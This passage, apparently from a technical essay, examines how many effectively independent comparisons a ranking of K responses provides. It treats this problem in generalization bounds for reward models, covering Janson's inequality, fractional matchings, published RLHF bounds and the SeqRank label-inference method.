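effective sample size = [K(K−1)/2] / [1 + 2(K−2)c].

The correlation c cannot be more than 1/2. To see why, divide the loss on a pair into four parts:

loss(A, B) = overall mean + h(A) + h(B) + g(A, B).

Here h(A) is how far the expected loss on pairs that include A is from the overall mean, and g(A, B) is whatever the other parts leave unexplained. The parts are uncorrelated, so the variance of the loss is 2Var(h) + Var(g). Two pairs that share A have only h(A) in common, so their covariance is Var(h). Therefore

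c = Var(h) / (2Var(h) + Var(g)) ≤ 1/2.

When the correlation c between pairs that share a response is 1/2, a ranking of K responses has an effective sample size of K/2. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, but its effective sample size is then only 4.5. The average length of the two responses in a pair is one statistic that reaches this limit. Its mean over all 36 pairs equals the mean length of the nine responses, which would form only 4.5 pairs if each response were used once.

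The effective sample size is larger than in the worst case for other statistics, such as the error rate of a reward model whose scores are independent of the judge's ranking. Among the three comparisons of any three responses, two of the correlations between errors are 1/3 and the third is −1/3, so the average is 1/9. The table shows the effective sample size in this case and in the worst case.

| Items ranked | Pairs | Effective sample size, c = 1/9 | Effective sample size, c = 1/2 |
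|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 21 | 9.9 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 36 | 14.1 | 4.5 |

When c = 1/2, error bars based on the number of pairs are too narrow by a factor of √(K−1), which is about 1.7 for rankings of four responses and 2.8 for rankings of nine. Unless c is zero, the effective sample size for large K grows in proportion to K rather than K².

A shared prompt lowers the effective sample size further because it correlates pairs that have no response in common. If that correlation is 0.1, the worst case for a ranking of nine responses falls from 4.5 independent comparisons to 3.3. No ranking could then be worth more than 10 independent comparisons, however many responses it contained.

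Hoeffding also turned the K/2 limit into a guarantee. The six pairs among four responses form three sets of two non-overlapping pairs, such as A–B with C–D. Each set contains two independent comparisons, and the average over all six pairs is the average of the three sets' averages. Because the exponential function is convex, the exponential of the overall average is at most the average of the sets' exponentials. Any bound on the expected exponential for the average of two independent comparisons therefore also holds for the average of all six. For K responses, the guarantee is the one for K/2 independent comparisons, with K/2 rounded down. Janson later extended this idea to any dependency graph.

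### When faster rates return

*Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, by Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis, applies this theory to learning. The data are m independently drawn items, each with a hidden value, and in each pair the item with the higher value wins. The learner chooses the rule that gets the fewest of the m(m−1)/2 pairs wrong. A large pool of independently drawn trajectory segments would fit this description if a judge ranked them all in one order.

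Their first result limits the excess error, which is how much worse the chosen rule is than the best available one. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

4E[R] + 4√(ln(1/δ)/(m−1)),

where R is a Rademacher average over only m/2 non-overlapping pairs, rounded down. Both terms usually shrink in proportion to 1/√m. As Clémençon and colleagues observe, the same bound holds for a learner who uses only those non-overlapping pairs and throws the rest away. In this analysis, the extra pairs add nothing to the guarantee.

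The extra pairs do reduce the variance, and a finer analysis takes advantage of that. In the division of the loss above, the h parts contribute a variance that shrinks like 1/m, while the variance from the g parts shrinks like 1/m². With many items, the average over all pairs therefore behaves almost like an ordinary average of m independent terms. The bound improves if the variance of h is small for rules that are close to the best possible one. (For this purpose, h and g describe the difference between a rule's loss and the best rule's loss.) The precise condition is

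Var(h) ≤ constant × (excess error)^α, with α between 0 and 1.

The part of the excess error that comes from limited data is then of order

(V log(m) / m)^(1/(2−α)),

where V, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the set of rules is. If α = 0, the error shrinks roughly like 1/√m. If α = 1, it shrinks roughly like 1/m. Ignoring the logarithm, going from 100 items to 10,000 would reduce the error 10-fold in the first case and 100-fold in the second.

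The condition holds with α = 1 when an item's features determine its value exactly. If the values are noisy, it holds for every α below 1, provided the noise has limited variance and the items' underlying qualities are spread out rather than concentrated at a few levels. Clémençon and colleagues also consider items that are either good or bad, with a probability of being good that depends on their features. Their argument again requires only that these probabilities be spread out, because it uses all the pairs. The same argument with non-overlapping pairs would require a minimum gap between the probabilities of any two different items, which is possible only if the probabilities take discrete values.

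Independent pairs with equally little noise could achieve a rate close to one over the number of pairs, which is faster than 1/m because a list of m items has about m²/2 pairs. The 1/m rate therefore doesn't justify counting pairs as independent samples, even though it is proportional to one over the square root of their number. These results also describe a single list that keeps getting longer. Datasets for language models mostly grow by adding prompts, each with a short ranking, so using all the pairs can improve the constant in the bound but not the rate.

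### The whole ranking as one observation

Theory for independent data applies unchanged if the rankings are independent and each ranking counts as one observation. Averaging the losses on a ranking's pairs gives one number per ranking, and those numbers are i.i.d. when the rankings are. Hoeffding's proof then factors the expectation by ranking, McDiarmid's inequality replaces one whole ranking at a time, and the Rademacher argument swaps whole rankings. The labels inside a ranking can depend on each other in any way, including through the prompt, the judge's mood and the absence of cycles.

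In their analysis of rankings, Zhu and colleagues group the errors in each ranking's labels into a single vector. They assume that vectors from different rankings are independent, but they make no such assumption about the errors within a vector. Their bounds shrink as the number of rankings grows.

The drawback is that this count does not increase when labelers rank more responses to each prompt. The next table assumes that labelers ranked nine responses to each of InstructGPT's 33,207 prompts. It shows the margin of error that Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% probability for the error rate of a reward model chosen in advance.

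| What counts as an observation | Number | Margin (percentage points) | What must be independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair | 1,195,452 | ±0.12 | All pairs |
| Each non-overlapping pair, four per ranking | 132,828 | ±0.37 | All responses and the judge's impressions of them |
| Each ranking | 33,207 | ±0.75 | Rankings |
| Each labeler | 40 | ±21 | Labelers |

Split rankings violate the assumption in the first row. The second row's assumption is doubtful because responses to the same prompt share its difficulty, and the third doesn't account for the habits of labelers who each ranked responses to hundreds of prompts. The last row allows for those habits, but its margin is too wide to be useful, since it would hold even if each labeler's roughly 830 rankings contained no more information than one.

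These margins are worst-case because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the numbers. Bernstein's inequality also uses their variance, so its margin narrows if averaging the loss over a ranking's 36 pairs reduces that variance. Researchers can therefore count each ranking as one sample and still benefit from the extra pairs, without knowing the correlations between labels.

### Analyses that hold the responses fixed

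Another approach treats the prompts and responses as fixed and only the labels as random. Zhu and colleagues do this for pairwise comparisons. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and estimate the weights from N comparisons. Their error bound shrinks in proportion to √(d/N) and holds even when comparisons share responses.

The proof uses the surprise in each label, which is the outcome (1 if A beats B, 0 if it loses) minus the true probability that A wins. If that probability is 73%, the surprise is 0.27 when A wins and −0.73 when it loses. Once the items are fixed, the surprises are the only source of randomness. If they are independent, they mostly cancel out, however much the pairs overlap.

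If a different person judges each of the six pairs among four responses, the random variation in the labels can be independent, so all six can count as separate observations. Labels derived from a ranking can't be counted this way, nor can labels from one person whose opinions carry over from pair to pair.

Even with separate judgments, the guarantee covers less than a generalization bound. It bounds the average squared error in the predicted reward differences for the pairs in the dataset. Extending it to new prompts requires a further assumption, that the compared pairs cover the feature combinations that matter for those prompts. Zhu and colleagues make such an assumption to turn their result into a guarantee for a policy trained on the rewards. Six judgments comparing four responses to one prompt can therefore count as six observations about those responses, but they provide only one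 sample from the distribution of prompts.

### Published bounds that assume independent pairs

Several published guarantees for reward models use the number of pairs as the sample size. Luo and colleagues describe a dataset of N comparisons, each with its own sampled prompt and pair of responses, and apply Hoeffding's inequality directly to the N losses. In their simulations, every comparison has a newly drawn input and there are only two possible actions, so the data are independent. Their bound accounts for how well the comparison graph connects the actions, but not for correlation between the labels.

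*VRM* (2026) uses a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the average error of models drawn at random from a distribution. The bound includes a penalty that grows as training moves this distribution away from the starting one. *VRM* assumes that the N comparisons, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, are i.i.d. draws.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, come closest to discussing the problem. They assume that for any two responses, the difference between an annotator's biases is an i.i.d. draw from a logistic distribution. They point out that with three responses, the difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C, so the three cannot be independent. To solve this, they use the random utility model with independent Gumbel noise for each response, which leaves comparisons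 that share a response dependent. Their error bound is for data in which each response appears in only one comparison. They describe this as the usual situation for language models, but the bound does not cover rankings split into pairs.

All three theorems can be correct for the data they describe, but it would be a mistake to apply them to split rankings with N set to the number of pairs. If the rankings are independent, the simplest correction is to set N to the number of rankings and use each ranking's average loss.

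How much this correction matters depends on how quickly the bound shrinks as N grows. For rankings of nine, it makes a term that shrinks like 1/√N six times larger. Luo and colleagues bound the squared error of a neural reward model, and the main term in their bound shrinks more slowly, like N^(−β/(d+2β)) apart from logarithms, where d is the number of inputs and β measures how smooth the true reward function is. With the ten inputs used in their simulations and β = 2, the exponent is −1/7, and the correction makes the term only 1.7 times larger. With thousands of inputs, the correction would hardly change the term, because the term would shrink so slowly as N grows.

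## Error bounds that use a graph of dependent comparisons

An error bound that counts each ranking as one observation is safe, but for the same number of rankings it is no tighter when labelers rank nine responses instead of two. Counting every pair as an independent observation makes the bound too tight. Svante Janson's 2004 extension of Hoeffding's inequality allows counts in between, using the fractional chromatic number χ_f of the dependency graph. Many bounds for N independent labels still hold for dependent ones if N/χ_f replaces N.

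### Covering the graph with independent groups

A proof that assumes independent data fails on a whole ranking, but it still works on any group of labels that are independent of one another. To handle the dependence, one covers the graph with such groups, applies the inequality for independent data within each group, and combines the results with weights.

*Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* requires two sets of labels to be independent if no line in the graph connects them. Checking the labels two at a time is not enough. If someone tosses two fair coins and records whether each lands heads and whether they match, any two of these three facts are independent, but together they determine the third. A graph with no lines would therefore be wrong. Unnecessary lines don't invalidate the proof, so a graph that joins every label to every other is valid for any dataset,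 although it gives the weakest bound.

To see how the weights work, suppose different judges compare five independently drawn trajectory segments in a ring: A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E and E–A. Labels without a common segment are independent, so a group can hold at most two labels. Splitting the five labels into separate groups takes three groups, one of which contains a single label. It is more efficient to let groups overlap:

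- A–B and C–D
- B–C and D–E
- C–D and E–A
- D–E and A–B
- E–A and B–C

Each group gets a weight of 1/2. Every label is in two groups, so the weights of its groups add up to 1, and the total weight of all the groups is 2.5 instead of 3. The fractional chromatic number χ_f is the smallest total weight for which the weights of each label's groups add up to 1. Here it is 2.5, so the effective sample size N/χ_f is 5/2.5 = 2.

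### Janson's inequality

For losses between 0 and 1, Janson's inequality is

P(average loss − expected loss ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2ε²N/χ_f).

Independent labels form a single group, so χ_f = 1 and the formula becomes Hoeffding's inequality.

The proof follows Hoeffding's until the step that needs independence. Let group j have weight w_j and contain n_j labels, and let S_j be the sum of their losses. Each label's weights add up to 1, so the total loss is S = Σ w_j S_j, and the group sizes satisfy Σ w_j n_j = N. Now choose any positive numbers p_j that add up to 1. The exponential function is convex, so

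E[exp(s(S − E[S]))] ≤ Σ p_j E[exp((s w_j/p_j)(S_j − E[S_j]))].

This line holds however the groups depend on each other, which matters because they overlap and share responses. Inside a group the labels are independent, so each expectation on the right factors into a product. Hoeffding's estimate then limits it to

exp(s² w_j² n_j / (8p_j²)).

Making p_j proportional to w_j√n_j gives every group the same exponent, s²(Σ w_j√n_j)²/8. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

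(Σ w_j√n_j)² ≤ (Σ w_j)(Σ w_j n_j) = χ_f N.

The exponent is therefore at most s²χ_f N/8, compared with s²N/8 for independent labels. Setting s = 4ε/χ_f completes the proof. *Hölder-type inequalities and their applications to concentration and correlation bounds* (2015) proves the same result without splitting the sum into groups.

Calculating χ_f is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast on every graph. A simple substitute is the maximum degree plus one, where a label's degree is the number of other labels it is joined to. This number is never smaller than χ_f, so the bound remains valid but may be looser. *On the number of generalized Sidon sets* (2018), a combinatorics paper, uses Janson's inequality with this substitute. In a ranking of nine responses, each label shares a response with 14 others, so the substitute is 15. The 36 labels then count as 36/15 = 2.4 independent comparisons,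 while the exact χ_f gives 4.

### The count for a full ranking

A sports league in which every team plays every other team once faces the same grouping problem. The organizers need rounds in which no team plays twice. A schedule for five responses looks like this:

| Round | Comparisons | Sits out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B–E, C–D | A |
| 2 | A–C, D–E | B |
| 3 | B–D, A–E | C |
| 4 | C–E, A–B | D |
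| 5 | A–D, B–C | E |

Each round is a set of disjoint pairs, so its labels are independent if shared responses are the only source of dependence. For K responses, the schedule takes K−1 rounds of K/2 comparisons when K is even, and K rounds of (K−1)/2 comparisons when K is odd, because one response is left unpaired in each round.

No weighting of groups has a smaller total weight. When K is even, the K−1 labels that include A must all go in different groups, so the total weight is at least K−1. When K is odd, a group holds at most (K−1)/2 of the K(K−1)/2 labels, so the total weight is at least K. The fractional chromatic number is therefore K−1 for even K and K for odd K. Dividing the number of pairs by it gives K/2 rounded down.

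Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel (2009), in *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data*, obtained this count from a different cover. They took every possible order of the items and paired off the items in each. They listed each pair in both directions, which doubles the number of labels and their chromatic number and so leaves the ratio unchanged.

Wang, Liu and Jin use disjoint pairs to take K/2 independent comparisons, rounded down, from one ranking of K trajectories under the Plackett–Luce model. Their algorithm compares a new trajectory with a reference trajectory m times and averages the answers. Ranking K trajectories per query cuts the number of queries roughly in proportion to K, until a single query supplies all m answers. Janson's inequality lets developers average the loss over all the pairs, not just the disjoint ones, and still guarantees the precision of that many independent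 comparisons.

This guarantee also requires the items to be independent. Independently drawn trajectory segments can meet this requirement, but responses to the same sampled prompt do not, because they share the prompt's difficulty. The responses may be independent if the prompts are treated as fixed, but the bound then applies only to new responses to those prompts, not to new prompts.

The same method gives the effective number of comparisons for other ways of collecting them. If a judge picks the best of K responses, all K−1 labels share the winner, so no two can be in the same group and the choice counts as one comparison. *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* covers an equivalent case in classification, where each example gives K−1 pairs of the correct class and a wrong one, and the effective sample size is the number of examples. If a judge sorts responses into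 good and bad and developers pair each good one with each bad one, the effective number is the size of the smaller set. For example, four good and five bad responses make 20 pairs but count as four comparisons.

Developers can also use part of a ranking. Suppose they decide in advance to keep nine pairs that form a ring through all nine responses. The ring has a fractional chromatic number of 2.25, and 9/2.25 is 4, so by this measure those nine labels count as much as all 36.

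### A worked example: 1,000 rankings of nine responses

Suppose 1,000 independent rankings, each of nine responses, together yield 36,000 labels, and the loss on each label is between 0 and 1, such as 1 when a reward model misorders a pair and 0 otherwise. Labels from different rankings have no lines between them, so a group can include one round from every ranking. The whole dataset therefore has the same χ_f as a single ranking.

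For a reward model chosen before anyone looks at the data, the one-sided 95% margin is

ε = √(χ_f ln(20) / (2N)).

| Assumed source of dependence within a ranking | χ_f | Effective comparisons | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 36,000 | 0.006 |
| Shared responses | 9 | 4,000 | 0.019 |
| Shared prompt | 36 | 1,000 | 0.039 |

If the model misorders 30% of the pairs, the bound on its error rate for new comparisons is 30.6%, 31.9% or 33.9%, depending on the row. Using the maximum degree plus one in the second row would widen the margin from 0.019 to 0.025.

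The last row applies to language models if the aim is to predict preferences on new prompts. Reducing its margin to 0.006 would take 36,000 rankings. The middle row applies to items that don't share a prompt, such as independently drawn trajectory segments ranked in lists of nine.

### From a fixed reward model to a trained one

An error bound for a trained reward model must hold for every model that training could have produced. The Rademacher argument for such a bound requires that swapping labels leave their distribution unchanged. This fails for single labels in a ranking, where a swap can create a cycle, but holds within a group of independent labels.

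Usunier, Amini and Gallinari used this idea in 2005 to define fractional Rademacher complexity. With σ_i standing for a coin flip worth +1 or −1, it is

R* = (1/N) × E[Σ w_j max over models of Σ σ_i loss_i],

where the inner sum runs over the labels in group j. In the example with shared responses, nine groups of 4,000 labels cover the data, so R* is an average of nine ordinary Rademacher complexities, each for 4,000 observations. The maximum is taken separately in each group, so a different model can be the worst case each time.

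The resulting bound holds for all the candidate models at once. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expected loss ≤ training loss + 2R* + M√(χ_f ln(1/δ) / (2N)),

where M is the largest possible loss. For a linear model, R* has a simple limit. Suppose developers freeze the language model and train only the layer that turns its features into a reward. If the weight vector has length at most B and the feature vectors of two compared responses differ by at most Γ, then

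R* ≤ BΓ√(χ_f/N).

This limit applies to the pairwise cross-entropy because that loss never changes by more than the reward difference does. Both extra terms in the bound contain √(χ_f/N), so dependence increases both by the same factor.

If BΓ = 5, reward differences can reach 5 and the loss can reach 5.01. For the 1,000 rankings, the gap between expected and training loss is, with 95% probability, at most 0.085 if all pairs are independent, 0.255 if pairs that share a response are dependent, and 0.51 if all pairs from the same prompt are dependent. Giving every response the same reward produces a loss of 0.69, so the last bound is nearly useless, even for the simple reward model considered here. Training the whole network would require a larger complexity term.

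Ralaivola and colleagues made the same correction to PAC-Bayes bounds. Let P and Q be the distributions of models before and after training, KL(Q‖P) the penalty for moving from P to Q, and kl a measure of how far apart two error rates are. Their bound is

kl(training error ‖ true error) ≤ (χ_f/N) × [KL(Q‖P) + ln((N/χ_f + 1)/δ)].

With a training error of 30%, a penalty of 10 and δ = 0.05, the true error for the 1,000 rankings is at most 31.7%, 34.9% or 39.6%, depending on which of the three assumptions is used. The PAC-Bayes bound in *VRM*, which assumes independent comparisons, could use the same correction.

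*Sharper Concentration Inequalities for Multi-Graph Dependent Variables* (Shao and Wu, 2025) studies several learning tasks at once, each with its own dependency graph. Its error bound uses the variance of the loss and measures complexity only among functions with low variance. The bound shrinks like log(n)/n, while earlier bounds for this kind of data shrank like 1/√n. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 samples would reduce the new rate about 60-fold and the old one 10-fold. The fractional chromatic numbers still appear in the constant.

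Bounds based on algorithmic stability need a version of McDiarmid's inequality for dependent data, which *McDiarmid-Type Inequalities for Graph-Dependent Variables and Stability Bounds* supplies. The paper merges labels into bags so that the graph of bags is a forest, meaning it has no closed loops. For each way of merging, it sums the squared combined size of each pair of bags joined by an edge and the squared size of the smallest bag in each tree. The forest complexity, Λ, is the smallest such total.

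If each ranking is one bag, 1,000 separate rankings of nine items have a forest complexity of at most 1,000 × 36². The inequality then gives the same margin as 1,000 independent observations. For ordinary rankings, the inequality adds little to treating each ranking as a unit, but it can also be used when rankings are linked in a chain, as when each list of robot segments overlaps with the next.

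The stability bound also contains the term 2β(Δ + 1), where Δ is the maximum degree and β is the most that removing one training label can change the loss on any comparison. In the proof, a label and every label joined to it must be removed from the training data to make that label independent of the trained model. For a ranking of nine responses, that means removing 15 labels if labels are dependent only when their comparisons share a response, and all 36 if sharing a prompt is enough. For regularized kernel methods, β shrinks like 1/N. To use the bound, developers of neural reward models would need a similar guarantee for their own training procedure.

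### Weighting the comparisons themselves

Janson's inequality uses one χ_f for the whole dataset, so a small cluster of heavily dependent labels can lower the effective sample size for all of it. Ralaivola and colleagues illustrate this with a graph with a single line. If only two of 1,000 labels depend on each other, χ_f is 2 and the effective sample size is 500. Discarding one of those two labels raises it to 999. Developers have to choose in advance which labels to discard, or accept a looser bound if they choose later.

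Rankings of different lengths cause the same problem. If comparisons are dependent only when they share a response, 1,000 rankings of four responses have 6,000 labels, a χ_f of 3 and an effective sample size of 2,000. Adding one ranking of nine responses makes the guarantee much weaker, because it raises χ_f to 9 and reduces the effective sample size to 6,036/9, or about 671.

Wang, Guo and Ramon avoid this by giving each comparison its own weight. In their framework, where each example is a group of objects, a set of weights is a fractional matching if no weight is negative and, for every object, the weights of the examples that include it add up to at most 1. The total weight, |w|, is the effective sample size. For losses between 0 and 1,

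P(weighted average loss − expected loss ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2|w|ε²).

The proof replaces the product rule for independent data with an inequality:

E[exp(Σ w_i x_i)] ≤ Π (E[exp(x_i)])^(w_i).

To prove it, Wang, Guo and Ramon average over one object at a time while holding the others fixed. A product of powers is a concave function if the powers add up to at most 1, so averaging each factor first never makes the result smaller. The limit on each object's total weight ensures that the powers meet this condition at every step.

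The comparisons A–B, B–C and A–C show how fractional matchings can improve on Janson's inequality. Each label shares an item with both of the others, so χ_f is 3 and the three count as one independent comparison under Janson's inequality. In a fractional matching, the weights of the comparisons involving any one item can add up to at most 1. Each item here appears in two comparisons, so all three comparisons can have weight 1/2, for a total of 1.5. The comparisons A–B, A–C and A–D form the same triangle in the dependency graph, but their weights can total only 1 because all three involve A.

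In a full ranking of K responses, each response appears in K−1 pairs, so each pair can have a weight of 1/(K−1). The weights sum to exactly K/2, which is also the worst-case effective sample size for the variance. The 1,000 rankings of nine now count as 4,500 comparisons, and the margin falls from 0.019 to 0.018. In the dataset of mixed lengths, adding the ranking of nine raises the count from 2,000 to 2,004.5.

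The total weight of any set of comparisons is at most half the number of items, because each comparison uses weight from two items. If a robotics team labels every possible pair among 100 stored segments, its 4,950 labels have a total weight of at most 50.

When the comparison graph is irregular, a linear program can find the label weights with the largest total, and some of these weights may be zero. Suppose judges compare A with B, C and D, and also compare B with C. The best solution gives A–D and B–C a weight of 1 and the other two labels a weight of 0, for a total of 2. Equal weights could be at most 1/3 because A appears in three comparisons, so their total would be at most 4/3. The linear program's weights give the strongest guarantee of this type, but using them to train a reward model need not be the most accurate approach.

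Wang, Guo and Ramon also prove a version that uses the variance of the loss. For 4,500 effective comparisons, this version reduces the margin from 0.018 to only 0.017 if the true error rate is 30%, but to 0.008 if it is 5%. Their result for trained models covers squared error and has the same form as an earlier theorem for independent data, with |w| in place of the sample size.

Labels from one ranking violate the original assumption that each label is drawn independently once the objects' features are known. Under the Plackett–Luce model, treating the judge's impression of a response as one of that response's features solves this, because the impressions are independent and any two of them determine which of the two responses wins. If a judge's impressions are not independent, the judge must also be treated as an object that their comparisons share.

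### Three weights for a pair from a ranking

A prompt can be an object in the same way. Every pair in a ranking then includes the prompt, so their weights can add up to at most 1. The appropriate weight for each pair depends on what the labels share:

| Weight of each pair | Source of dependence | Total weight, four responses | Total weight, nine responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 6 | 36 |
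| 1/(K−1) | Shared responses | 2 | 4.5 |
| 2/(K(K−1)) | Shared prompt | 1 | 1 |

If all rankings have the same length, changing the weight multiplies the training loss by a constant and leaves the best-fitting reward model unchanged. The weight matters when lengths vary. A ranking of nine has six times as much influence as a ranking of four if every pair has a weight of 1, and 2.25 times as much if the weight is 1/(K−1). The two have equal influence if the weight is 2/(K(K−1)).

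For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs, which is the last of these weights. The theory of networked examples supports this choice because each prompt is only one independent draw from the distribution of prompts.

### Where the graph is too coarse

A dependency graph ignores the strength of each connection, so its count of effectively independent comparisons can be far too low. Suppose that sharing a prompt creates a correlation of only 0.01 between the losses on any two of a ranking's 36 pairs. By the design effect formula, the average loss over those pairs is as precise as an average over about 27 independent ones. Janson's inequality treats the 36 labels as one when they are all joined to one another in the graph, because the bound must also hold when all 36 losses are always equal.

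*Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* defends this approach on the grounds that it is usually easier to tell whether two observations are dependent than to measure how strongly. The survey suggests future research on weighted dependency graphs, which include the strength of each connection. Until there are bounds that use these weights, a low count from a graph is not evidence that the labels are strongly correlated.

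The problem gets much worse if labels from the same judge count as connected. If 40 labelers each contribute an equal share of the labels, the effective sample size is at most 40. If one labeler contributes a tenth of the labels, χ_f is at least N/10, so the effective sample size under Janson's inequality is at most 10. If one AI judge labels the whole dataset, every label is connected to every other, so the effective sample size is 1. The 95% margin is then 1.22, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1.

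Developers can avoid that result by treating the judge as fixed rather than as a random draw from a population of judges. A bias that the judge applies to every response is then part of what the reward model should learn. Labels from different prompts can be independent again if the judge's errors on them are unrelated. The guarantee then covers only how well the reward model predicts this judge's preferences, not those of other judges or of the people the judge is meant to represent.

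Holding the items fixed can make a similar difference. Wang, Liu and Jin compare every new trajectory with the same reference trajectory, so all their labels share an item. Under both Janson's inequality and a fractional matching, these labels would count as a single comparison. The algorithm still has a guarantee because its analysis treats the trajectories as fixed and only the judge's answers as random.

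The bounds for trained models also require every labeled comparison to have the same distribution as the new comparisons. Janson's inequality doesn't require this, since it limits how far the average loss is likely to be from its expected value even if the expected loss differs from pair to pair. But that expected value describes performance on new comparisons only if the training pairs are representative of them. If developers select closely matched responses for labeling, the average loss estimates how well the model does on closely matched responses. A small χ_f makes that estimate more precise but doesn't make it apply to other pairs.

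## Inferring extra labels from chains of trajectory comparisons

The bounds for dependent labels assume that developers fix the list of comparisons before anyone answers, but researchers who train robots and game-playing agents often use each answer to choose the next comparison. *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents SeqRank, a method that does this and also infers labels that nobody gave. If a person prefers segment A to B and B to C, SeqRank adds the label "A over C".

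### Two ways to chain comparisons

In ordinary pairwise collection, a person watches two new segments for every answer, so nine answers take 18 segments. SeqRank needs ten, because it compares each new segment with one the person has already seen. Sequential comparison uses the segment that arrived just before, while root comparison uses the best segment so far.

Hwang and colleagues illustrate both methods with ten segments whose true rewards, in order of arrival, are 2, 5, 1, 8, 6, 4, 3, 7, 9 and 10. The table shows how many labels each answer adds.

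| Newcomer's reward | Sequential: opponent | Sequential: new labels | Root: opponent | Root: new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 9 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | | 15 | | 26 |

Sequential comparison can infer extra labels only from consecutive answers in the same direction. If trajectories with rewards 8, 6, 4 and 3 arrive in that order, each loses to the one before it, so when 3 loses to 4, we can infer that it also ranks below 6 and 8. If the next trajectory has reward 7, it beats 3 and ends the sequence. In root comparison, a new trajectory that loses adds one label, but one that wins ranks above every earlier trajectory.

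This order of arrival happens to produce many labels. For ten segments in random order, the paper's formulas give averages of about 12.1 labels for sequential comparison and 14.1 for root comparison, out of 45 possible pairs. The root formula, 2(M − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M)) for M segments, is exact, but the sequential formula gives slightly too few. In sequential comparison, the two ends of a stretch of L segments get a label only if the rewards rise or fall all the way through, which has probability 2/L!. Ten segments contain 11 − L stretches of length L, and adding up the probabilities for all stretches of two or more segments gives the correct average, about 12.4 labels. With four segments, the average over all 24 orders is 3.75 labels, while the paper's recurrence gives 3.72.

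The reported ratios of 1.392 labels per answer for sequential comparison and 2 for root comparison are limits for very long chains, although a direct count gives a sequential limit of 1.437. Nine answers give 1.37 labels each with sequential comparison and 1.57 with root comparison. The root total for nine answers ranges from 9, if the first segment is the best, to 45, if every new segment wins, with a standard deviation of 4.7.

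### What an inferred label adds

Nine yes-or-no answers carry at most nine bits of information, and inferring more labels from them does not raise that limit. A reward model that fits the direct labels also fits the inferred ones, because it gives each segment a single score. If it scores A one point above B and B one point above C, it already scores A two points above C. Its loss on the inferred label "A over C" is then 0.13, compared with 0.31 on each direct label. Inferred labels therefore change how much weight training gives to different segments without adding new evidence.

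In sequential comparison, the inferred labels at least have the right odds. Suppose that the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and are independent once the segments are fixed. Sequential comparison infers a label for A and C only if the answers run A over B over C, or C over B over A. The ratio of those two probabilities is

exp(r(A) − r(B)) × exp(r(B) − r(C)) = exp(r(A) − r(C)),

which equals the odds in a direct comparison of A and C. The true rewards therefore still minimize the expected loss, even though the answers decide which pairs receive a label.

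Root comparison lacks this property because every inferred label favors the newer trajectory. Suppose B has beaten A. If C then beats B, the method adds the label "C over A". If C loses to B, the method adds no label for A and C. For a given order of arrival, the inferred label for A and C can only favor the later of the two, so its frequency cannot match the Bradley–Terry probability. Shuffling the order of arrival removes at least part of this bias.

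### The error bound for SeqRank

Hwang and colleagues bound the gap between training loss and expected loss by a multiple of

√((Δ + 1)/S),

where S is the number of labels, direct and inferred, and Δ is the maximum degree of the dependency graph. This is the general bound for graph-dependent data, with the maximum degree plus one standing in for the fractional chromatic number. The multiple can grow as fast as M², where M is the number of segments in each round of labeling, so the bound is useful only for short chains.

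Two lemmas limit the degree over T rounds, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

- sequential: Δ ≤ 2 + ln(1 + M/ln(1/(1 − δ)))
- root: Δ ≤ M(2 − δ) − 3

Hwang and colleagues then set δ to 1/T. Their bound shrinks like √(ln(T)/T) for separate pairs and root comparison, and like √(ln(T)²/T) for sequential comparison.

The extra logarithm for sequential comparison comes from the proof technique. With δ = 1/T, the first lemma's limit is about 2 + ln(1 + MT), which grows with the number of rounds. But each round has only M segments, so a pair can share a segment with at most 2(M − 2) other pairs. For ten segments, that is 16, regardless of the number of rounds. Using 2(M − 2) instead of the lemma's limit gives sequential comparison the same rate as the other two methods.

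The sequential lemma also fails when δ stays fixed. For ten segments and δ = 0.05, it bounds the maximum degree by 7.3, but a run of six rising or falling segments produces a degree of at least 9. About 1.2% of rounds contain such a run, so several hundred rounds will almost certainly include one. The corrected rate does not depend on this lemma.

Two methods can have the same rate but different constants. After T rounds of nine answers, separate pairs have 9T labels and a degree of 0, so the square root is √(1/(9T)). Root comparison has about 14.1T labels and a degree of up to 16, which gives √(17/(14.1T)). This is 3.3 times as large, so root comparison would need about 11 times as many rounds to reach the same value.

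Another result in the paper favors SeqRank, with training loss falling fastest under root comparison and slowest under separate pairs. The result rests on the number of gradient steps, which grows because more labels fill more training batches. Developers could take just as many steps by going through a smaller dataset several times, so it does not show that inferred labels make the reward model more accurate on new comparisons.

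The bound also requires the training pairs to resemble the pairs on which developers want good predictions. SeqRank samples segments uniformly, but its pairs are not a uniform sample. In root comparison of ten segments, the best one always ends up in a labeled pair with each of the other nine. Those nine pairs are 20% of all 45 possible pairs but nearly two-thirds of the 14.1 that root comparison labels on average. In sequential comparison, the inferred pairs are easier than usual. If rewards are spread evenly over a range, the ends of a three-segment run differ by half the range on average, and two random segments by a third of it.

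The pool of segments also changes, because the agent keeps learning from the reward model while people label its behavior. Labels from early rounds therefore influence which segments exist in later ones. A graph that connects only labels from the same round omits this dependence.

### How SeqRank performed

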